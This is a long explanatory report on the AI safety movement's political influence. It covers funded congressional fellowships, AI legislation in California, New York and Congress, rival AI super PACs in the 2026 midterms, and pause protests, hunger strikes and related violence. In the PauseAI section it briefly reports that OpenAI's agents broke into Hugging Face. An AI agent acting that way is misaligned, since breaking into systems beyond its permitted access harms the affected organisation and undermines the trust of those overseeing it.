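Donors who paid for AI safety research also paid to put people in government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship to place technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. A new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, came to run it. By October 2023 more than a dozen of its AI fellows were working in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation.

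A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries, so a senator gets an expert for free. Congress badly needed them, because few of its staff understood AI. Three senators were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

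Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, a think tank that advises the government, for research on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a licensing proposal to several policy specialists and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told them it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Open Philanthropy was funding both Alstott's employer and fellows in some of the offices that would consider proposals like his. RAND said that no funder influenced its conclusions.

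Tim Stretton, who works for a group that monitors Congress, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or send them to particular offices. Its claim about how it chose fellows is weaker because, according to a 2022 document about the fellowship, the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes, though it would also value ideological diversity. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that AI licensing would protect a few rich companies from competitors because only they could cope with it.

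The companies disagreed on licensing. Altman supported it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said it "looks like picking winners". Their disagreement makes it hard to see the fellows as agents of the AI industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a more serious complaint. He thought Congress would pay attention to AI only once, and that the network was using up that attention on speculative dangers. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law on present harms, and by November 2024 Transformer was reporting that Schumer's framework was "dead".

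The people whom field-builders placed in policy jobs have outlasted the bills. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's 2025 review as saying that its programmes had moved more than 150 people into technology policy in three years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026), an advertisement for the programme, says that over 90% of fellows take full-time policy or government jobs afterwards. Both figures come from Horizon, and some of these people would have gone into policy anyway. Still, the figures show that the field-builders achieved their aim of having knowledgeable people in place before a crisis.

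### The extinction statement and Britain's summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Hinton signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It proposed no law or limit, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it, and no signatory could later be accused of breaking it. It was mainly useful to politicians, who could now talk about extinction without seeming like cranks because the people building the technology had already done so.

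Britain's government changed its tone quickly that year. Its AI white paper in March had hardly mentioned existential risk and treated it as unlikely. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the same three companies, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. The meeting came six days before the statement, so Sunak was already interested, though the statement made the summit easier to explain.

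Sunak also set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whose essay that April had warned of a race to "God-like AI". Computer Weekly reported that within 11 weeks the taskforce had hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The last three belong to the AI safety community, and the government would have struggled to find such people so quickly if nobody had spent years training them.

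Opponents saw the movement's influence in London as a takeover. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) warned that private interests could unduly influence the taskforce. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that ministers had dismissed eight experts who were once expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. The dismissals fit the complaint that fear of extinction pushes out concern about present harms, but their timing alone doesn't show that this fear caused them.

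The prime minister deserves much of the credit or blame. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* describes the summit as Sunak's own major initiative and judges that he could claim some successes, although voters were unlikely to notice. On the summit's second day, 2 November 2023, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute, and in October 2025 a former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The institute tests leading models, some before release, but can't forbid companies to release them. The network probably had more influence over what the institute studies than over whether Britain has one.

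ControlAI then campaigned to turn this official interest into binding law, and 112 lawmakers backed the campaign. But Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, so their support was less daring than it looked. Parliament has still not passed such a law.

### What became of the laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Insiders helped bring it about, and they had good access. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, for example, had overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House. But officials were under pressure to respond to ChatGPT anyway, and the order also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, which mattered more to the network's critics. Trump cancelled the order on his first day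 back in office, in January 2025. The testing body Biden's administration set up survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

California's SB 1047 owed more to the network than any of the other measures. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill and help write it, and this one's sponsors included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether they were being used for anything risky.

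Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. The network had kept attention on the subject, and Encode sponsored this bill too, but Newsom signed it because of the academics' advice and Wiener's willingness to accept a weaker bill.

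SB 53 may also be the first of these laws to change a company's behaviour. In July 2026, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that Musk's company SpaceXAI had released its Grok 4.5 model without any safety information, and that it might now face consequences under the law. Meta had just published an account of its tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks and for loss of control, though it might have done so without the law. A penalty that made SpaceXAI publish something similar would be much better evidence of steering.

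New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. State legislator Alex Bores co-wrote it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It comes into force in January 2027, so its effects are not yet known.

Congress could have made both state laws unenforceable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was worried about children and her state's musicians, abandoned a compromise and moved to strike the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but that margin overstates the opposition, because even the ban's main supporter in the Senate, Ted Cruz, voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed.

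Leicht's July 2026 essay *The Flood* describes the alliance against the moratorium as "almost impossibly broad". It included child safety groups, trade unions, populists from both parties and AI safety groups. The victory protected the AI safety network's work in the states, but the governors and attorneys general could probably have blocked the moratorium without the network's help.

### Two rival political funds

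In August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate vote, the industry's supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. The network wants light regulation and one national set of rules to override state laws. By April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave $25 million.

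Supporters of regulation responded with their own network, Public First. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for public education can free other donors' money for elections.

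The industry would have resisted regulation anyway, but state bills gave it something specific to fight, and the safety network had helped to write the most ambitious one. The movement is therefore probably partly responsible for Leading the Future. It is entirely responsible for Public First and for the accusation that came with it, that two sets of AI millionaires were fighting over who would write the rules.

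The industry's advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI. When an attack advertisement also leaves AI out, a legislator who supports an AI bill can't easily answer it by defending the bill, because voters are hearing about something else.

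Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026, and his primary became the most expensive test of this method. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money affected who won more than it affected the winner's position on the issue. The spending may still have served its purpose if it discouraged other state legislators from writing AI safety laws. The loss was also expensive for Public First, which put about a quarter of all its 2026 election spending into the race.

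Leading the Future then lost some of its support because of the victory. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Bores's defeat mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Axios observed in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the industry's money had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which safety campaigners had been trying to do for years.

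### The administration attacks effective altruism

In September 2026 senior officials began to attack effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the armed forces. Forlini sees this as a way to discredit concerns about AI before they lead to laws. The administration feared losing ground to China, and slowing AI development could hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted.

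The movement was easy to attack. In a 2024 survey by its own forum, about 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32. Some members had argued for open borders, and opponents readily circulated those arguments. Members also had financial and job ties to Anthropic, and the officials could use a charge dating from the Politico investigation. Conservative media had already repeated it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted the same complaint from Stretton about conflicts of interest. Academics who wanted Congress to act on bias and privacy had helped supply an argument that officials now used against any AI regulation.

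The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began. Company leaders were calling for a slowdown in the same weeks, so the poll can't separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of those calls. The attacks could still work on a smaller audience that a national poll wouldn't pick up. A Republican senator who privately worries about AI now has to consider whether colleagues will call him an effective altruist.

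### Who won in November 2026

Both funds claimed success in the congressional elections. NDTV Profit reported these results, with the last two rows counting candidates for Congress. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | light federal rules that override state laws | stricter safeguards |
| Spent | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
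| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million, from a tracker that covers only House and Senate seats. It leaves out races such as Florida's for governor, on which Leading the Future spent over $2 million. The winner, Byron Donalds, then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

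The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a fund can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake's results. Fairshake's candidates won 84 of 92 races, or 91%, but they were clear or likely favourites in 74 of those races and won all 74. In the 18 competitive races, where money might have mattered, they won 10, or 56%.

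Leading the Future used the same strategy. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The biggest exception came late, in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Republicans the network supported in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

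Public First can point to more useful victories. Wiener won a seat in the House, and so did Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Wiener was already a prominent state senator and might have won without the money. Public First also supported several Republicans who lost, which matters because a law needs votes from both parties.

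Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. That is far above the few per cent a movement might need to change one legislator's mind, but voters can call several things a major factor without changing their vote over any of them. The question also combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity bills or the effect on their town. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and no AI safety group had to persuade them to do so.

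The Democrats won control of Congress, and many of them had run against the AI industry, as *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes. But the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The AI issue may have decided some close races, but the Democrats would probably have gained many seats without it.

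### Whether safety money could discredit the cause

In *The Flood*, Leicht worried about what would happen when employees of AI companies became rich and started giving to politics. If their money reaches only a few organisations, he argued, it will provoke opponents and make the public suspicious, and could even ruin the issue for everyone. He said heavy spending by the industry had already led some candidates to stop talking about AI, and thought money for AI safety could have the same effect.

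His main example was the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte had presented the month before. It would have written the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements did not discuss what the draft would do for AI safety.

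Leicht saw two reasons for this. The safety groups expected a better deal later, and they wanted to keep the alliance that had beaten the moratorium, most of whose members would never accept losing state laws. He found both reasonable, but thought that a politician who saw how Trahan was treated would hesitate to propose any compromise. He wanted donors to fund many competing groups, including some that would support such a deal. He admitted that he liked the draft and that it was unlikely to pass anyway.

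He and the policy writer Dean Ball had made an earlier version of this case, urging safety advocates to leave the wider coalition and make a deal quickly. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* rejected it, arguing that the two overstated the threat from industry super PACs. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim was more sympathetic to the Trahan draft and warned that waiting could have serious drawbacks. But he pointed out that safety advocates would not decide whether it passed, since House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the election and Republican leaders were reportedly doubtful too.

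The election result supports the critics' view of the super PACs. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million and several embarrassing defeats, and the groups that had waited for a better deal got a friendlier Congress. Leicht and Ball's second reason for hurrying has held up better. They expected child safety and jobs to crowd out the risk of losing control of advanced systems as AI became a bigger issue. The winning Democrats, who owe the safety groups little, talked mostly about data centres, jobs and billionaires.

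Even a friendlier Congress can't easily pass a strict law. Leading the Future's spokesman reminded its opponents after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could still veto it. An industry trying to block legislation needs far fewer allies in Congress than a movement trying to pass it, so Leading the Future may still benefit from its spending despite its election losses.

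Leicht's central fear remains untested, because most of the new money had not gone into politics by November. Public First outspent its rival, and there is little sign that voters punished its candidates for it. But $63 million is small compared with what Anthropic's employees could give before the 2028 election, and Leading the Future also plans to spend again in that election.

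## PauseAI and other protest groups

PauseAI, the best-known protest group in the field, has spent about a hundredth as much since 2023 as the more than $63 million Public First spent on a single election. It grew out of a failed open letter from late March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they refused, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The first version had more than 1,100 signatures, according to *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025), and the total later passed 30,000. Signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

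The letter made the idea of a pause famous, but no laboratory agreed to one, and companies that ignored the letter lost nothing. In April, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present the delay as a concession, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter.

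Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring to keep up the pressure. In May 2024, a year after its first protest, the group announced demonstrations in 14 cities, but the one in London drew only about 20 people, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Its leaders described their methods as very moderate and ruled out sit-ins and encampments for now.

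### PauseAI's figures and other people's

Most of what is known about PauseAI's size comes from the group itself. In their fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that the group spent under $600,000 in three years and has an organised presence in more than 15 countries, with thousands of supporters and volunteers. They also say it had enough money to last only until October 2026. Its spending comes to about $200,000 a year, while Coefficient Giving alone was granting about 500 times as much for AI safety.

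The sign-up figures come from PauseAI itself, and the Guardian reported them in an article that Formosa Deportiva republished. About 100 people a week volunteered after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, twice as many as before. In the week in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, 681 people volunteered, nearly 14 times the rate before the break-in. The figures are plausible, because other groups also reported a surge of interest. But filling in a form takes a minute, and PauseAI hasn't shown how many of the 681 were still active a month later.

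Outsiders can check the size of a march. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people for its London march of 28 February. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, which supports the group's own count. The co-organisers, Pull the Plug, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

Some of PauseAI's work is too small to make the news. In comments on the LessWrong version of the appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an Australian volunteer described spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, a member of the politician's staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Another Australian, a maths teacher with no political connections, had been emailing and meeting politicians since early 2025 and thought it was working, though "way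 too gradually". A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter. These accounts fit PauseAI's theory that politicians rarely hear from worried voters. They also suggest that one person can get a hearing with little effort in a country where few others are trying, although Australia, as the teacher pointed out, is not a major player in the AI race.

### Groups with other aims and methods

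Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence, and its members break the law to get attention. Two of its founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that they bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters several times. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for doing so, and the Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.

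Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, makes a much smaller demand. It wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause development of the most advanced models if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same", as Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes it. A company that makes this promise can carry on until all its rivals have agreed, which makes the promise easy to accept but limits its value. An executive who is sure that a Chinese rival will never stop can sign without expecting to have to pause. The demand would begin to matter if enough leaders made the promise that the rest had to explain why they hadn't, and if somebody could check whether each laboratory had stopped.

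Pull the Plug is a British group founded around the turn of 2026 by Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It wants citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people whose decisions on AI would be legally binding. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) gives the group's aim as "a real say in how AI is used in our lives". This aim is compatible with PauseAI's but different, since an assembly might well decide against a pause. Its tactics also differ. In the autumn a few of its roughly 300 members got into a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff threw them out. Another climbed on a chair at a conference, and the clip of her speech got 153,000 likes on Instagram.

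Irreplaceable launched in the United States on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. It wants AI paused and placed under public control. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that it was recruiting student leaders for walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October, with each paid organiser covering about a dozen campuses. That target reflects the group's ambition and budget, and is not evidence of how many students would walk out.

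In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, the statement set no time limit and did not cover less advanced systems. More than 100,000 people signed it, from Hinton and Bengio to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. By the end of May 2026, about 1% as many people had signed MIRI's pledge to march on Washington. The statement and the pledge differed in wording and publicity, but a gap that wide suggests that for every hundred people who will sign a statement, perhaps one will promise to travel to a march.

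Crowds at the protests have grown, but not steadily.

| Protest | Size | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, May 2024 | about 20 | ReadWrite |
| London, summer 2025 | a few dozen | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | about 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | a few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
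| San Francisco, July 2026 | about 400 | Financial Express |
| London, November 2026 | hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

The July march took place a few days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. On 17 September, soon after Coxon's resignation, Stop the AI Race marched again in San Francisco, and only dozens came, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because the July march was on a Saturday and this one was on a Thursday. Still, PauseAI's sign-ups had just multiplied, and neither this march nor the one in London in November drew a crowd to match. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, once said that one reason for low turnout at her group's protests is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

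### The split between the two PauseAIs

Leicht expected a movement to break up when its leaders changed their demand, but PauseAI split even though both sides still want a pause. In September 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had "recently split acrimoniously". He sided with the global group but added that the Americans were not monsters, just "hostile and annoying".

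The comments on PauseAI's appeal suggest that Elmore's conduct drives away some potential donors and attracts others, though the commenters had already taken a position. One critic accused Elmore of personally attacking him and others on Twitter, and said he had asked both organisations several times to stand up against the attacks. He also thought the global group was playing down how closely the two had been linked at the start. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts and liked many of them, partly because Elmore thinks independently of effective altruism.

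A third commenter argued that what either PauseAI group does will reflect on the other as long as they share a name. The global group's power to withdraw the name from a national group is supposed to prevent this, but either that power never covered the American group or the global group hasn't used it.

The timing was also bad for a group that wants a movement ready before a crisis. When the recruits came, Alexander had to tell Americans that they could ask the global group whether it was expanding into their country, join the American group despite its flaws, or try Stop the AI Race. A pause movement most needs members in the United States, because most of the leading companies are there.

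### Who pays for the protests

Irreplaceable comes closest to the case Leicht feared, in which donors' money makes real public anger look manufactured. It offered organisers $2,000 a week. If each organiser covered a dozen campuses, reaching 100 colleges would take about nine organisers and cost $18,000 a week. That is more than four times PauseAI's average weekly spending across all countries. Irreplaceable's website names two funds but no donors. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said the campaign originated there.

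Protos, a site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, presented all this as a scheme to advance effective altruists' agenda, and quoted a sceptic who called it astroturfing. The shared employee is a fact, but the scheme is Protos's interpretation, and students who walk out of class have their own reasons, whoever paid the organiser. Still, Leicht predicted the accusation a year earlier, and it appeared within weeks of the group's launch. Keeping the donors secret makes the accusation more damaging, because if the Center for AI Safety or its funders are paying, a reporter will probably find out, and the story will then be about the concealment.

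Pull the Plug has a similar problem, because it shouts at technology executives while taking money from an anonymous person who works in the AI industry. That backer may simply be frightened of AI, as many AI employees are, but members have no way to judge the backer's motives.

PauseAI has less money and is easier to defend. It wants more funding, and its complaint of neglect is reasonable given how little it gets compared with research groups. Its record doesn't settle whether a bigger budget would help. Its $200,000 a year for more than 15 countries is too little to test mass protest fairly, so its lack of major victories is weak evidence against the idea. But turnout at marches seems to depend less on the number of paid staff than on frightening news and people's free time, which funding can't provide.

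### Jobs, data centres and extinction

One of PauseAI Australia's directors estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*, Alexander warned readers that about half the participants in the San Francisco march of July 2026 would be "random anti-data-center-type groups", and said he thought it had to work this way. Marchers that day complained about rents and layoffs, and some carried signs against "slop", the low-quality material AI produces in bulk. In London, Transformer met three picture-book authors and illustrators who had come because AI companies were using their work.

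So the membership has become mixed, as Leicht expected, but the demands have changed much less. Stop the AI Race asked for the same conditional promise in March and in July, and PauseAI's Australian director says they always bring conversations with politicians back to extinction. People also can't be sorted neatly by motive. Hunter Glenn told the Los Angeles Times (*They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, 2026) that he lost his job as a copywriter soon after his company adopted AI tools. He protests outside Anthropic and is more worried about civilisation than about jobs.

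The stronger evidence for Leicht is which groups people support when they have a choice. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that now opposes data centres, grew its list of supporters from 400 to 4,000, more than ten times the membership of Pull the Plug. A data centre has a specific site and a planning hearing, and local people can defeat it. Safety campaigners still control their own groups, but they are a small part of a much larger revolt that has little to do with them.

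A commenter on PauseAI's appeal passed on a different worry, that skilled political operators will take over the public anger that amateurs gather. AI companies could respond to demands for a halt by setting up a body to regulate themselves. The body would have a say in which research is permitted, and it would forbid outsiders' research but exempt its own members in the name of safety. The public would get its "pause", while the most dangerous work continued with fewer competitors. He cited as a precedent the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain American railways and which, on one reading of the history, ended up protecting them from competition.

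PauseAI replied that a clear demand and members trained to recognise such tricks make this harder. One of its directors said that when he proposed guidelines for ethical investors to a meeting of national groups, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns pointed out within minutes that companies could use them for this purpose. That is encouraging, but the members who attend federation meetings are the least likely to be fooled. Another commenter observed that the objection applies to every attempt at regulation, with or without a movement behind it. The person who had raised the objection partly agreed, and still supports campaigning for a halt.

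### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat linked to Stop AI. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says Kirchner had told a friend that he was done and that it was too late for non-violence. He then disappeared, and his friends warned the police that OpenAI's staff might be in danger. He was still missing when the Journal published its report the next year. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

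PauseAI's ban on illegal protest kept the group from being linked to that affair, but it may also have encouraged its most impatient members to leave and form a group with looser rules. On the other hand, Kirchner's friends noticed the danger and called the police, and an angry man without such friends would have been harder to stop.

PauseAI found it much harder to distance itself from the April 2026 attack on Altman's house, because the suspect had posted in its chat. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, who reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Transformer found that people in AI circles condemned the attack while many outsiders cheered it, and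 one Instagram user asked how to contribute to bail. The comments are an unpleasant sign of how some people feel about AI executives, but the people who post them are a poor sample of the public.

Other attacks had no known connection to fear of extinction. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis politician and left a note reading "no data centers". In September, vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, thinks anti-AI violence will quite likely increase if governments ignore demands for accountability.

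It is hard to find any effect of all this on public opinion. The largest shift on record came in September 2026 and went in the protesters' favour. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year. AI then ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. This happened around the time of Coxon's resignation, five months after the petrol bomb attack. So the attack didn't prevent people from turning against AI, though they might have turned sooner or in greater numbers without it. Nothing in Shor's figures suggests that marches contributed much to the change.

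Fournes is more worried about lawful-minded groups that adopt disruptive tactics. He calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and expects it to provoke an "immune response" from society that the companies could use against the whole movement. The study of Just Stop Oil suggests that he may be too pessimistic about the effect on a moderate group like his. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, cited Insulate Britain to Transformer as another example. The group blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, and the public disliked it. Insulate Britain declared that its direct action had failed, but Rogers's organisation credits it with making insulation a prominent issue and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. But insulation is cheap and popular, and stopping a trillion-dollar industry is a much bigger demand.

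### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing the most advanced AI and do everything he could to end the race. Days later Trazzi began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reported that Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on water, vitamins and electrolytes. Several publications covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

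Trazzi had asked for less than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say he would stop releasing frontier models if the other laboratories also stopped. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis whether he would support a collective pause, and he answered "I think so", which Stop the AI Race quotes on its website. This was more than Reichstadter got from a much longer hunger strike. Hassabis may have had Trazzi's strike in mind, or he may just have given the natural answer to a question that didn't commit him to anything.

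The next strike began after Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes protests by two groups outside the company's offices that day. Former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke at the first rally against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Stop AI protesters then sat down in front of the doors, and police arrested and cited four people.

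A few days later 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike at the same address. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that he wanted Anthropic to give up recursive self-improvement, spend its money on lobbying for a treaty between the United States and China, and warn its users directly. A second protester soon joined him. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if anybody met just one. This was a sensible change from 2025, since Anthropic could end the strike by doing something easy, such as publishing a warning that AI might kill everyone. Callender was still fasting when Pho met him on 2 December.

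A hunger strike of more than 40 days would probably be bad press for Anthropic, as Callender thought, but the company is used to alarming headlines, having just told investors that its technology could threaten humanity's existence. Hunger strikers usually succeed by shaming someone responsible for their welfare, such as a prison governor. Anthropic can say that Callender is free to go home, and giving in might encourage more hunger strikes.

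### Whether a protest has changed a decision

No law or delayed release can clearly be traced to these protests. The closest candidate for an effect is the agreement of September 2026, when Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all said the industry should control its pace. Trazzi had been asking company leaders for roughly this kind of public commitment for a year, and Alexander noted in July that Anthropic and DeepMind seemed open to it. But the leaders spoke after a summer of accidents and a famous resignation, and they didn't make the promise Trazzi wanted. He was protesting outside their offices again within a week. The protests may have made a collective pause a familiar idea by then, but the 2023 letter and Yudkowsky had done so too.

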